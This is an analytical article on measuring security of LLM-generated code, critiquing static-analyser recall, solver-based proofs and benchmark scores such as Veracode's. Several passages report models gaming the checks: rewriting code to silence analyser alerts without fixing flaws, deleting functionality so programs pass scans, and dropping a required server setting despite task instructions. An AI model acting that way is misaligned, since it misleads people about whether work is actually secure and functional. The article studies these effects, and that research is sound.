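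Finally, GPT-4o-mini wrote a solution, and Bandit and Semgrep scanned it. If neither tool raised an alert, DeepSeek rewrote the task to encourage riskier code, up to three times. The benchmark excludes tasks whose solutions still produced no alerts.

In the current version of RiskyPy, which has 101 tasks, this last test eliminated only 12 combinations. The choice of areas probably had more influence, since analysers have many rules for shell commands and XML parsers. Authentication and authorisation is also one of the 12 areas, but the tools never reported missing authorisation or cross-site request forgery. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark may favour what these two analysers detect.

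Recall on RiskyPy was high partly because the tools flagged nearly every program, and a tool that flagged all of them would have a recall of 100%. The tools flagged about 90 of DeepSeek's 96 insecure programs and 99 of its 115 secure ones.

On SecEvalPlus, the tools flagged only 4% to 6% of working programs. One reason is that many tasks involve checks that a program should make, and the tools seldom have a rule for a missing check. Another is that the security tests are strict. In one task, a model must write a function that lists the files in a folder. The annotators' insecure example pastes the folder's name into a shell command, so an attacker can add a command that deletes files. The function below does not use the shell.

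```python
def find_files(directory):
    return sorted(os.listdir(directory))
```

One test passes this function a folder name followed by `; rm MyImportantFile.txt`. The function looks for a folder with that whole name, finds none and raises an error, as the test requires. Another test passes an empty name and accepts only a `ValueError`, but Python raises a `FileNotFoundError`. A third passes `None` and expects an error, but Python lists the current folder. If the last two count as security tests, as the paper's description suggests, the function is insecure by the benchmark's standard, although no attacker can use it to run a command.

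Wang and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that a program should stop when it receives bad input. That is a reasonable standard for careful programming, but an analyser that reports nothing about `find_files` hasn't missed a command injection. Between 62.0% and 87.3% of working programs failed at least one security test, and an unknown share of those failures may be harmless in the same way. The recall of 4.2% to 5.6% could therefore understate how well the tools find real vulnerabilities.

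A simplified calculation shows how much the mix of flaws can matter. Suppose an analyser catches 90% of the programs with a dangerous call and none of those that only lack a check. If *s* is the share of insecure programs with a dangerous call, then

recall = 0.9 × s

The analyser's recall is 90% when every insecure program contains a dangerous call, but 4.5% when only one in 20 does. It detects dangerous calls equally well in both cases, so its recall on a benchmark is a poor predictor of its recall on other code unless that code has a similar mix of flaws.

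BaxBench falls between the other two, but its recall is probably too high. Every task requires the application to listen on all network addresses, and an alert about this is enough to count the application as caught, even if the tools miss the flaw that the exploit used. These alerts seem to account for most of the flagged DeepSeek applications, so the tools may have identified the exploited flaw in far fewer than 32.4% of the exploitable ones.

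### What the models did with the alerts

Lunghi and colleagues also tested whether the alerts could help a model write safer code. Their method, Steering, scans the code line by line with Semgrep. After each alert, it deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore any recommendation that conflicts with the task.

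The table shows the share of tasks for which DeepSeek produced a program that was both working and secure.

| Benchmark | Without feedback | With Steering |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPy | 52.5% | 64.4% |
| SecEvalPlus | 31.4% | 34.8% |
| BaxBench | 38.9% | 28.6% |

The gain on RiskyPy is statistically significant. The share of programs judged secure rose from 54.3% to 77.6%, but the share that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. A gain of this size may not require static analysis. DeepSeek reached 63.5% with Self-Refine, an older method in which the model criticises its own code without an analyser. But Self-Refine used 18.3 times as many output tokens as generating the program once, compared with 1.7 times for Steering, so the analyser greatly reduced the tokens needed for the improvement.

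The small gain on SecEvalPlus could be due to chance. Semgrep raised so few alerts on those tasks that DeepSeek received little feedback to act on.

On BaxBench, Semgrep's feedback flagged the required network setting, and the three models removed it in 79 of 83 cases, even though they were told to prioritize the task. Typically they made the server accept connections only from within its own container, so users could no longer reach it. Attackers couldn't reach it either, and the share of DeepSeek applications that the exploits broke into fell from 32.1% to 22.2%.

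FDSP, an earlier method that repairs code using Bandit's report, had an even stronger effect. No exploit succeeded against the repaired applications, but only 2.4% of DeepSeek's still worked and none of the Qwen models' did. Counting only successful attacks would have made the repaired applications look perfectly secure.

Neither Qwen model improved significantly with any method, and the kind of repair seems to explain part of the difference from DeepSeek. One Semgrep rule calls for replacing Python's standard XML parser with a hardened version, which usually requires little more than a substitution. DeepSeek resolved 30 of 99 such cases and broke two programs. Removing `eval` is harder because the program then needs another way to do the same work. DeepSeek removed it in 21 of 33 cases without breaking any program, while Qwen-72B succeeded in 2 of 63 and broke 23 programs.

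How successful the feedback appeared depended heavily on the measure. Lunghi and colleagues compared four analyser-guided methods across the three models on RiskyPy. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. When they judged security by GPT-5.1's verdicts instead, the share of working and secure programs rose significantly in only two comparisons, both with DeepSeek.

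One possible explanation is that the models learned to avoid the alert without removing the flaw. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) warns that static analysis can reward such superficial rewrites. In 8.6% to 12.1% of the RiskyPy cases in which an alert interrupted Steering, the final program worked and no longer triggered the rule but was still insecure. Not all of these cases are disguised flaws, because the remaining vulnerability may have been unrelated to the alert.

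False alarms probably explain more of the difference. GPT-5.1 classified between 39% and 52% of the working programs flagged on RiskyPy as already secure. When a model rewrites such a program to pass the scan, the number of clean programs rises but security doesn't improve. With only 73 tasks, a modest real gain could also fail to reach statistical significance.

Chenail-Larcher and colleagues saw a similar trade-off with two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Seed-Coder-8B. When they asked the models to repair every program that Bandit had flagged, the share without Bandit alerts rose from 5–10% to 52–60%, but the share of working programs fell by about half.

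Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out alerts that contradict the task before the model sees them, because telling the model to ignore them was not enough. They also suggest requiring the model either to fix each finding or to use the specification to justify why the program needs the flagged behaviour, but they have not tested this. A stronger model working as an agent that can run its own code might notice that its server had become unreachable.

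## Does solver-based proof show a larger gap?

A solver can cover every possible input, whereas a test or an exploit covers only the inputs that somebody tries. The largest published gap comes from a study that used a solver to prove vulnerabilities in generated code. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports that six common tools together missed 97.8% of the proven vulnerabilities, slightly more than the share Bandit and Semgrep missed on SecEvalPlus. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, which makes COBALT, the detector that produced the proofs, so they have a commercial interest in the result. COBALT also analyses code without running it, so the study compares one static analyser with six others.

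### How a solver proves that a line can fail

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a formula with unknowns and searches for values that make it true. It returns any values it finds as a witness, and it can often prove that none exist when that is the case. Lecture slides from the University of Washington use the example `if(x == 10) bug();`. Each random 32-bit number a program tries has a one in 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) chance of triggering the bug, while a solver given the condition `x == 10` returns 10 immediately.

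Most of the proofs in the tool comparison concern C, a language in which programs request memory by the byte. To store *n* whole numbers of four bytes each, programmers often write:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Blain and Noiseux found this pattern in code from all seven models they tested. COBALT first searches for such lines with no check on the size of `n`. It then writes the fault condition as a formula, n × 4 < n, in which `n` can be any 32-bit number and the product also has 32 bits. No positive number satisfies this in ordinary arithmetic. But a 32-bit result that reaches 2^32 starts again from zero, as an old car's mileage counter does after 99,999. The solver, Z3, therefore finds a witness, n = 2^30 + 1:

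4 × (2^30 + 1) = 2^32 + 4, which wraps to 4

The program requests four bytes of memory, enough for one number, and then tries to store more than a billion numbers there. The second number lands outside those four bytes, and an attacker who controls the numbers may be able to take over the program.

This is an integer overflow (CWE-190). GCVE's *Integer Overflow or Wraparound* describes it as a calculation that can wrap even though the programmer assumed the result would always be larger than the original value. The database links 4,729 vulnerabilities to this type.

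### Ninety proofs and two alerts

For the main study, Blain and Noiseux gave seven models 500 prompts each, split equally among five areas: memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and input handling. COBALT flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. The rate by model ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. By area, it was 87% for integer arithmetic and 25% for cryptography. Z3 produced a witness for 1,055 programs, and the other 900 or so findings are based only on pattern matching.

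The 97.8% comes from an older and smaller collection of 250 programs, which five models wrote from 50 prompts. COBALT flagged 162 of them, and Z3 produced a witness for 90 of those.

| Tool | Programs scanned | Programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 250 (C and Python) | 16 |
| Bandit | 163 (Python) | 5 |
| Cppcheck | 87 (C) | 0 |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 87 (C) | 0 |
| FlawFinder | 87 (C) | 4 |
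| CodeQL | The 90 with a witness | 0 |

The tools flagged two of the 90 programs, which gives the miss rate of 88 in 90. In both cases Semgrep flagged `strcat`, a C function that joins two pieces of text without checking whether the result fits in the available space. None of the tools reported any of the overflows that Z3 had found, so counting flaws instead of programs would give a miss rate of 100%.

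Some of the paper's other totals are wrong or misleading. Blain and Noiseux write in the abstract that the six tools combined flagged 7.6% of the programs, but that figure covers only Semgrep and Bandit, and CodeQL never scanned the other 160 programs. They also write that the three C analysers missed 96.9% of COBALT's findings on C, but that calculation includes 82 Python programs. COBALT flagged 80 C programs and FlawFinder flagged four of those, so the correct figure is 95%.

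### The same line with 64-bit sizes

Z3's result is correct for the formula it received, but it shows that the program has the flaw only if the formula accurately describes the program and the computer it runs on.

In C, `sizeof(int)` has the type `size_t`, which is 64 bits wide on ordinary modern computers. The multiplication therefore takes place in 64 bits, and the program requests 4 × (2^30 + 1) = 4,294,967,300 bytes, or about 4.3 gigabytes. `malloc` either reserves that much or reports failure. A program that ignores the failure will probably crash, which can be a problem for a server, but the program doesn't write a billion numbers into a four-byte block.

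No other positive 32-bit count causes a wrap either, because four times the largest is less than 2^34. If `n` is signed, a caller could pass −1, which C would convert to 2^64 − 1. The product would then wrap to 2^64 − 4, a request so large that `malloc` would fail.

Small changes to the formula therefore change the solver's answer.

| Possible values of n | Width of the product | Solver's answer |
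|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2^32 − 1 | 32 bits | n = 2^30 + 1, product wraps to 4 |
| 0 to 2^32 − 1 | 64 bits | No solution |
| 0 to 2^64 − 1 | 64 bits | n = 2^62 + 1, product wraps to 4 |
| 0 to 1,000, because the program rejects larger counts | 32 bits | No solution |

As the third row shows, a function that accepts a 64-bit count has the flaw on a modern computer too. *Arbiter*, a 2022 paper, describes a search for several kinds of flaw in 76,516 Ubuntu programs for 64-bit processors. The search produced 436 alerts about miscalculated buffer sizes, in 366 programs. Many small devices still use 32-bit processors, where the first row applies.

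To exploit the overflow, an attacker also has to be able to supply a count that triggers it. One of the prompts asks for a C function that reads `n` integers from a file and returns them as an array. Any visitor can trigger the overflow if a server takes `n` from the first bytes of an uploaded file, but no attacker can if the rest of the program always calls the function with 12. COBALT's formula lets `n` take any value, which amounts to assuming that an attacker chooses it. That is a sensible precaution for a function in a public library, but the solver hasn't proved that an attacker can choose `n`.

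As Blain and Noiseux describe it, the formula contains nothing else from the program. Z3 solves the same formula for every unguarded `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` and gets the same result, so in practice the pattern search determines which of these programs count as vulnerable. If a program limits `n` in a way the search doesn't detect, Z3 will still return 2^30 + 1. COBALT therefore depends on a list of acceptable checks, much as a taint rule depends on its list of sanitisers.

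This affects another of the paper's results. When Blain and Noiseux told the models to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow, the share of flagged programs fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and the memory tasks hardly improved. They conclude that the models learned unsafe habits from their training data. That may be so, but the check they recommend is:

```c
if (n > SIZE_MAX / sizeof(int)) return NULL;
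```

This condition is never true for a positive 32-bit count on a 64-bit computer. A program that omits it behaves exactly like one that includes it, but COBALT would flag only the one without it.

*Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) describes a method that connects the solver more closely to the program. It is based on KLEE, a tool that follows the paths through a program and collects the conditions for reaching each point. When KLEE finds a memory error, the method runs the unmodified project code on the solver's input. This removes false alarms caused by a language model writing an unrealistic test setup.

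### Seven findings put to the test

Blain and Noiseux also tested seven selected findings and report that they confirmed six. For the C programs, they used AddressSanitizer, a compiler feature that adds checks to a program to detect memory accesses outside the permitted area.

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Two memory tasks based on the same prompt | Access beyond the end of a block |
| Memory task | Request for too much memory |
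| Memory task | Read beyond the permitted area |
| Password storage | Password recovered |
| Database query | All records extracted |
| Unpacking a zip file | Python blocked the attack |

The abstract describes the six confirmations as crashes under AddressSanitizer, but two of them, an SQL injection and a password test, did not involve memory. The SQL injection is convincing because it extracted every record, including an invented credit card number. However, analysers have had rules for this kind of flaw for decades. In the password test, Blain and Noiseux recovered a six-letter password in 0.01 milliseconds by looking up its fingerprint in a table they had prepared. This works whether the fingerprint is fast or slow to compute, provided the program didn't mix a random value (a salt) into the password first.

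Requesting too much memory is almost the opposite of the central example, in which the program requests too little. *CAROL* (2026), a paper about automated bug-finding, lists excessive allocations separately from integer overflows, as CWE-789. An excessive allocation can still crash a server.

How the test programs were built matters for the two cases of access beyond a block. GCC, the compiler that Blain and Noiseux used, normally produces 64-bit programs on a 64-bit machine. Such a program requests 4.3 gigabytes for the witness 2^30 + 1, and the second number fits easily. To get the four-byte block, a tester has to compile for a 32-bit processor, for instance with the option `-m32`, or store the product in a 32-bit variable before passing it to `malloc`. The second method is fair only if the model's code did the same.

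The AddressSanitizer report printed in the paper doesn't match a four-byte block. AddressSanitizer keeps one marker for every eight bytes of memory, and the excerpt has four markers for fully usable memory directly before the faulty write. The block therefore seems to have held at least 32 bytes. A count of 2^30 + 8 would produce a 32-byte block in 32-bit arithmetic, but so would a test program that simply requested room for eight numbers and wrote a ninth.

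*RootSink* (2026) distinguishes the bad access that such a tool reports from its root cause, the earlier mistake that made it possible. AddressSanitizer confirmed a bad write here, but tracing it to the multiplication requires reading the test's source code.

A real memory error may also be of little use to an attacker. Frama-C's *Finding unexpected bugs in the DARPA CGC corpus* (2019) describes a program that read one byte past the end of an array. The Frama-C team, which develops an analyser for C, considered the error unlikely to be exploited.

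The tests can also miss real flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) gives an example from FreeType, a library for displaying fonts. A debugger showed that the program used a position outside the permitted zone, but AddressSanitizer reported nothing because the program had reserved more memory than it needed. Some of COBALT's findings could therefore be genuine even if a test produced no error.

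The zip file result also depended on the platform. The generated code would unpack files to any path the archive specified, including outside the intended folder, but Blain and Noiseux report that Python 3.12 raised an error and the attack failed. They still count the program as vulnerable because the dangerous pattern is present. A warning is reasonable because the code could be exploitable on another version. Since they selected the seven cases themselves, the six successes don't show that six-sevenths of the 1,055 proofs would hold up.

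### What were the Python findings?

Of the 90 programs with a witness, 68 were in C and 22 in Python. CodeQL flagged none of them. Blain and Noiseux explain the misses in both languages by saying that data-flow analysis can't detect an overflow in `malloc(n * sizeof(T))`.

Python programs don't normally call `malloc`, and Python integers grow as needed instead of wrapping, so `4 * (2**30 + 1)` is 4,294,967,300. Integers can wrap in libraries such as NumPy, which store them in a fixed number of bits, but the paper doesn't mention any programs that use them. It also doesn't describe what Z3 proved about the 22.

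If COBALT applied the 32-bit formula to ordinary Python numbers, those findings are false and CodeQL correctly reported nothing. If the formulas concerned something else, such as how quickly an attacker could guess a password, the findings may be correct, but the explanation of why CodeQL missed them doesn't apply. Without the 22, the miss rate would be almost the same, at 66 of 68 (97.1%).

### Models reviewing their own code

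Blain and Noiseux also gave 89 of the 90 programs back to the models that wrote them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable. Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its programs, while GPT-4o flagged 12 of its 18. Blain and Noiseux conclude that models have the knowledge to recognise these flaws but don't apply it when they write code.

The result suggests that asking for a review is worthwhile, but every program in the test was supposed to be vulnerable, so the test measures the models' recall and not their false alarms. A better test would include programs with a proper limit on `n` and require the model to name the faulty line.

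### What the 97.8% measures

The 97.8% is the share of COBALT's solver-backed findings that were in programs the other tools did not flag. COBALT's score on this collection is 100% by construction, since a flaw counts only if COBALT found it. Nobody established whether the 88 programs COBALT passed were safe. Based on the counts in the paper's table, Semgrep or Bandit flagged eight of them.

The choice of flaw also favours COBALT. When a function takes `n` from an unknown caller, CodeQL has no untrusted source from which to trace a path. CodeQL has a query for integer overflow, *ArithmeticTainted*. *Dataset Viewer*, a page that displays a public test set, includes a task based on this query. The program in that task reads a number from the command line and adds 100 million. Blain and Noiseux acknowledge that CodeQL's overflow queries generally need a path from an untrusted source, yet they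 call the flaw structurally undetectable. They could have tested that claim by placing the same functions in programs that read `n` from a file or a network connection.

The figure is still useful for anyone generating C code for small devices. None of the six tools warned about an unguarded multiplication, which can be a serious vulnerability on a 32-bit processor. The figure is of very little use for assessing the web applications in earlier sections. The five areas include SQL commands, file paths and password storage, but the study was not designed to test rate limits, missing authorisation or framework attributes.

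Moving to a solver wouldn't by itself close those gaps. The fault condition for an overflow follows from the rules of arithmetic and is the same in every program. In the online shop, a solver could find a negative order at once from the formula quantity × 20 < 0, but somebody would first have to specify that a total must not be negative. Cluzel points out in *Exploits generation using formal methods* that code can be free of undefined behaviour, the class of errors that includes reading past an array, and still not do what it is supposed to do. For the password-reset route, the formula would need the number of guesses the owner is willing to allow, and for `[Authorize]` it would need a list of who may delete products.

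## Can a security score based on static analysis be trusted?

The studies discussed so far tested analysers against an independent ground truth. Researchers who compare language models often trust the analyser instead. They scan each model's code and report the share of programs without alerts as a security score, so each insecure program that the analyser misses raises the score. In the invented example, the analyser flagged 20 of 100 programs, but 40 were insecure. The model would score 80%, although only 60% of its programs were secure.

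### What an early Copilot test left out

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) reports an influential early test of this kind. For the main experiment, the researchers wrote 54 unfinished programs in Python and C, each designed so that a careless completion would contain a specific weakness from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous. GitHub Copilot generated up to 25 completions for each. Of the 1,084 usable programs, 477 (44%) contained the targeted weakness.

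CodeQL checked most of the programs, but the researchers read the code themselves where a weakness depended on context or didn't fit a query. According to their tables, they judged 14 of the 54 scenarios by hand, covering 270 programs. These included every scenario for four types of weakness: dangerous file uploads, missing authentication, exposure of sensitive information and poorly protected credentials. In one scenario, the program had to provide a web page that only administrators could open, and a person who has read that requirement can tell whether the page enforces it.

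Seven of the 25 types had no scenarios. Pearce and colleagues left out missing authorisation because they considered it a fault of a program's architecture rather than a coding error. They left out cross-site request forgery because a scanner would have to compare the code in the browser with the code on the server, and server-side request forgery because it involves several interacting components. These were reasonable choices for a test of short, single files, and an appendix explains them. But the 44% doesn't include these weaknesses, so it can't be used to estimate how often Copilot omitted an authorisation check.

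Many later researchers kept CodeQL and dropped the reading. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, found that work on safer code generation relied mainly on CodeQL, and Firouzi and Ghafari's survey of 2025 papers found a similar reliance on static analysers. The practice continues. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, define their score as

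security ratio = programs CodeQL calls secure / (all programs − duplicates − programs that do not compile)

Their tests cover 26 types of weakness, including server-side request forgery. They don't cover missing authorisation, cross-site request forgery or any of the four types that Pearce and colleagues judged entirely by hand. When a benchmark leaves out the weaknesses that need a human reader, a model can introduce them often without lowering its score.

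### Three analysers, three scores

The choice of analyser also matters for the weaknesses that remain. Dai and colleagues examined four methods for making models write safer code. SVEN steers a model with a learned prefix, SafeCoder retrains it on secure and insecure examples, and CodeGuard+ changes how the model chooses each token. PromSec repeatedly revises the code and the prompt until an analyser such as Bandit stops raising alerts. The team scanned the resulting code with CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer, another free analyser.

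The table shows the scores for GPT-4o on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks.

| Analyser | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with PromSec |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Bandit | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Bearer | 64.0% | 68.6% |

PromSec made the code safer, made it very slightly worse or had no effect, depending on the analyser. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored 99.0% with CodeQL, so CodeQL's score couldn't distinguish the two models.

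The team checked a random sample of programs by hand to find out which analyser was right. The programs came from Mistral-7B, a small open model, combined with SVEN. The team also used the sample to test two language models as reviewers. The last column shows the security score that each reviewer's verdicts would produce.

| Reviewer | Insecure, flagged | Insecure, missed | Secure, flagged | Secure, not flagged | Score |
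|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 19 | 0 | 21 | 95% |
| Bandit | 3 | 18 | 2 | 19 | 88% |
| Bearer | 9 | 12 | 6 | 15 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 1 | 18 | 3 | 10% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 21 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 0% |

The correct score is 50%, because 21 programs were insecure and 21 were secure. The paper gives the sample size as 44 but doesn't explain why every row adds up to only 42. The two missing programs couldn't change the result much, because even if both were insecure and CodeQL caught them, it would still have missed 19 of 23 insecure programs.

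The language models made the opposite mistake, flagging secure programs as vulnerable. Of the 21 secure programs, Qwen flagged 18 and Llama flagged all 21. Dai and colleagues report a false positive rate of nearly 50% for the models, which is roughly the share of the models' alerts that were false.

CodeQL caught 2 of the 21 insecure programs, and with so small a sample, that result is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 1% to 30%. Some of the labels may also be debatable, judging by the paper's main example of a flaw that CodeQL missed. The task asks for a function that runs "the provided backup shell script", and the generated function does so without checking the script for malicious commands. The team labels this command injection, which is correct if strangers can choose the script, but if only the system's administrator can, the function works as intended. Even so, about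 half of the 19 misses would have to be mislabeled for CodeQL to have caught even a fifth of the insecure programs.

### Missed flaws and broken programs

A program that doesn't work can also avoid alerts. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on CodeSecEval, a set of Python tasks with tests for both function and security. CodeSecEval includes a version of SecEvalPlus, on which Bandit and Semgrep caught only about 5% of insecure programs. In the combined evaluation, a program counts as secure only if it passes the tests and CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all find no vulnerabilities.

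| Method | Score from a static analyser | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 7.0% |
| SafeCoder | 54.6% | 10.2% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 15.5% |

The paper's headline comparisons have two problems. The text attributes SafeCoder's 54.6% to CodeQL, but in the detailed results that is Bandit's score, and CodeQL's is 64.8%. The combined scores are also impossibly high. A program must pass the tests to pass all four checks, and only 5.8% of SVEN's programs, 3.0% of SafeCoder's and 13.3% of PromSec's passed the tests. The combined scores for SVEN and SafeCoder are almost identical to GPT-4o's scores alone, so the tests may have been left out of the calculation. The test results are a better basis for comparison.

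The drop is even larger when measured against the tests, but missed flaws explain only part of it. CodeQL raised alerts on 1.5% of PromSec's programs, while 60.0% did not run properly. Even if every alert was on a broken program, at least 58.5% of the programs were broken but still counted as secure. The same reasoning gives a range for each method. All figures are shares of the programs requested, including the fifth to a quarter that SVEN and SafeCoder never produced.

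| Method | No CodeQL alert | Passed the tests | Broken, no alert | Ran but failed a test, no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 33–46% | 15–28% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 28–37% | 25–33% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 59–60% | 25–27% |

Broken programs therefore account for at least 69% of PromSec's drop, 54% of SVEN's and 46% of SafeCoder's. Missed flaws account for at most the amount in the last column, and probably less, because Tessa and colleagues also counted programs there that ran but did the wrong thing.

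An analyser that finds no vulnerability in a broken program may be correct, even though analysers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times according to the paper's abstract. In one of the paper's examples, PromSec produced a function that crashes at once because it reads a web request in a way the request object doesn't support. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all found no vulnerability, and the researchers agree that there was none, so the mistake was to give the model credit for a secure program.

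Methods that respond to alerts can systematically produce programs that raise no alerts but don't work. Dai and colleagues looked at DeepSeek-Coder programs that worked but raised alerts. PromSec turned 43% of them, 63 programs, into ones that raised no alerts and no longer worked. The team read all 63 and found that PromSec had simply removed the vulnerable code in 58. In another case, CodeGuard+ left only the import lines and the function's name.

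Researchers can fix this part of the problem fairly easily by running functional tests first and scoring only the programs that pass, as Lunghi and colleagues did. But functional tests won't reveal the flaws that static analysis misses.

### Thirty-seven types of weakness or ten

Some studies count the types of weakness a tool reports instead of the programs it flags. In *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) asked ten older models to write C and C++ programs for 84 prompts. Each model answered once as an ordinary assistant and once with an instruction to write secure code. They scanned the results with CodeQL, Snyk and CodeShield, a tool Meta built for generated code.

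| Tool | Types found, ordinary assistant | Types found, security instruction |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 37 | 29 |
| Snyk | 10 | 12 |
| CodeShield | 3 | 2 |

The instruction helped according to CodeQL's count but did slight harm according to Snyk's. Much of the difference between the tools comes from their rules. Snyk had rules for 31 types of weakness in C and C++, and CodeShield had 23 rules in all, so neither could have reported 37 types.

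CodeQL's 37 CWE types may also come from far fewer distinct kinds of mistake, because one alert can carry several CWE numbers. In each model's results, four types concerning file paths (CWE-22, 23, 36 and 73) have identical counts, probably because one query carries all four labels.

Broken code distorts these results too. CodeQL can analyse C and C++ only if the program compiles, and Shahid and colleagues report that Llama 2 was among the models with the most files that did not. When prompted as an ordinary assistant, Llama 2 had six findings of CWE-252, a failure to check whether an operation succeeded, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had 44. With the security instruction, Llama 2 had none, but it produced only 62 of the 84 programs. A ranking based on these alerts would favour Llama 2 partly because some of its programs were missing or did not compile.

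### Veracode's leaderboard

The best-known security scores for language models come from Veracode, a software security company. The first edition used 80 programming tasks that a model could complete securely or insecurely, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). Models wrote insecure code in 45% of cases. The prompts do not mention security, and Veracode tests the models alone, without the tools and reviews that a coding agent might add.

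The tasks cover four languages and only four types of weakness: SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run their code in another visitor's browser. In log injection, an attacker puts line breaks into their input to forge entries in a program's log.

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56%, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in first place at 68%. Pass rates vary widely by type of vulnerability, from 87% for cryptography and 83% for SQL injection to 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection. The average is therefore a poor estimate of how likely most programs are to be secure, since a team that mostly writes database queries faces different risks from one that builds web pages.

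The average also depends on which tasks and models it includes. The four rates have a simple average of 49%, not 56%, so either the types have different numbers of tasks or the figures cover different sets of models. Different sets of models must explain at least part of the gap, because Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports averages of 53% for large models and 51% for both medium and small models, and no mixture of those three groups can average 56%.

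Pass rates also vary by programming language. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports 62% for Python and 29% for Java. Veracode suspects that models learned outdated practices from old Java code. That is plausible, but an analyser has different rules and framework models for each language, so stricter Java rules could explain part of the gap. Checking a sample of the Java failures by hand would help separate the two explanations.

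In late October, Veracode (2026) announced that the average had risen six points to 62%, which it called the first meaningful gain since 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first place at 73%. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, found that scores for cryptography and SQL injection had barely moved, and that cross-site scripting had risen only from 15% to 18%. Nearly all of the improvement was in one kind of flaw, which by elimination is log injection. This is real progress if the programs now clean their log entries properly, but it is much narrower than a six-point rise in "security" suggests.

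The record for the highest score is less clear. Veracode gives the previous high as 68%, but in November of the year before, Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini on its 80-task test and called it the highest score to date. Each task is worth 1.25 percentage points, so 73% and 72% differ by less than one task. If a model attempts each task once, its score has a standard error of about five points. A lead of one or two points on such a test is no reason to choose one model over another.

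A pass means only that the scan did not find the weakness the task was designed to provoke. The program may still not work, although Veracode reports that nearly all the code is syntactically correct. It may also be insecure in other ways. For example, the repaired `find_user` would deserve a pass for SQL injection even in the clinic, where it lacks an access check. None of the four weakness types covers missing authorisation, rate limits or business logic.

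A failure can also be a false alarm. A function that writes a visitor's name to a log is open to log injection if the log is plain text, but not if the logging library encodes line breaks. Veracode itself says that some of these weaknesses depend on data flow and application context. The announcement of the July results gives no recall or precision for the scoring, so readers can't tell how many failures are false alarms.

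Veracode has a commercial interest in a low pass rate, because it sells static analysis and tools for fixing code. It used its own analyser to score the first edition, and the July announcement recommends another of its products, Veracode Fix, for repairing generated code. This interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and any missed flaws would make the models' code look more secure than it is, but it is a good reason to ask for independently checked samples.

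### When one tool can compare models

Defenders of these scores can reply that an imperfect tool can still support comparisons if its errors are consistent, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos low still shows whether somebody has lost weight. Veracode says its method is consistent enough to make the trends "genuinely reliable".

A fixed tool also makes very large tests practical. Sun and colleagues took 25 completions for each of 53 prompts at three randomness settings, and repeated everything ten times. That is almost 40,000 programs for each version of each model, before removing duplicates. A team of experts could not realistically read them all, and different experts would not apply exactly the same standard.

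A little algebra shows when the reply works. Let *V* be the share of a model's programs that are insecure, *R* the analyser's recall and *f* the share of secure programs that it wrongly flags. The security score is then

S = 1 − RV − f(1 − V) = 1 − f − (R − f)V

If the analyser has the same *R* and *f* for two models, the difference between their scores is the true difference multiplied by *R − f*. As long as *R* is greater than *f*, the safer model gets the higher score, even if the analyser misses most flaws.

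But the difference between two models' scores may be too small to notice. In the hand-checked sample from Dai and colleagues, *R − f* was about 0.10 for CodeQL, 0.14 for Bearer and 0.05 for Bandit. If one model wrote insecure code 20 percentage points less often than another, their scores would differ by about two points with CodeQL, three with Bearer and one with Bandit. Detecting differences this small takes far more than 80 tasks. For Llama, *R* and *f* were both 1, so every model would score zero.

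The harder condition is that *R* and *f* must be the same for both models. This can be tested with the results Lunghi and colleagues published for Bandit and Semgrep. The table compares the share of working programs that passed the scan with the share that were secure according to each benchmark's ground truth.

| Benchmark | Measure | Qwen-14B | Qwen-72B | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | Passed the scan | 17% | 63% | 66% |
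| BaxBench | Secure | 33% | 39% | 59% |
| SecEvalPlus | Passed the scan | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| SecEvalPlus | Secure | 13% | 19% | 38% |
| RiskyPy | Passed the scan | 25% | 23% | 10% |
| RiskyPy | Secure | 43% | 42% | 55% |

On BaxBench and SecEvalPlus, the scan ranked the three models in the right order, but the gaps between them were badly wrong. DeepSeek's actual lead over Qwen-72B on BaxBench was 20 points, compared with three in the scan. On RiskyPy, DeepSeek was clearly the safest of the three by GPT-5.1's verdicts, which served as the ground truth but are open to dispute. The scan ranked it last, far behind the other two.

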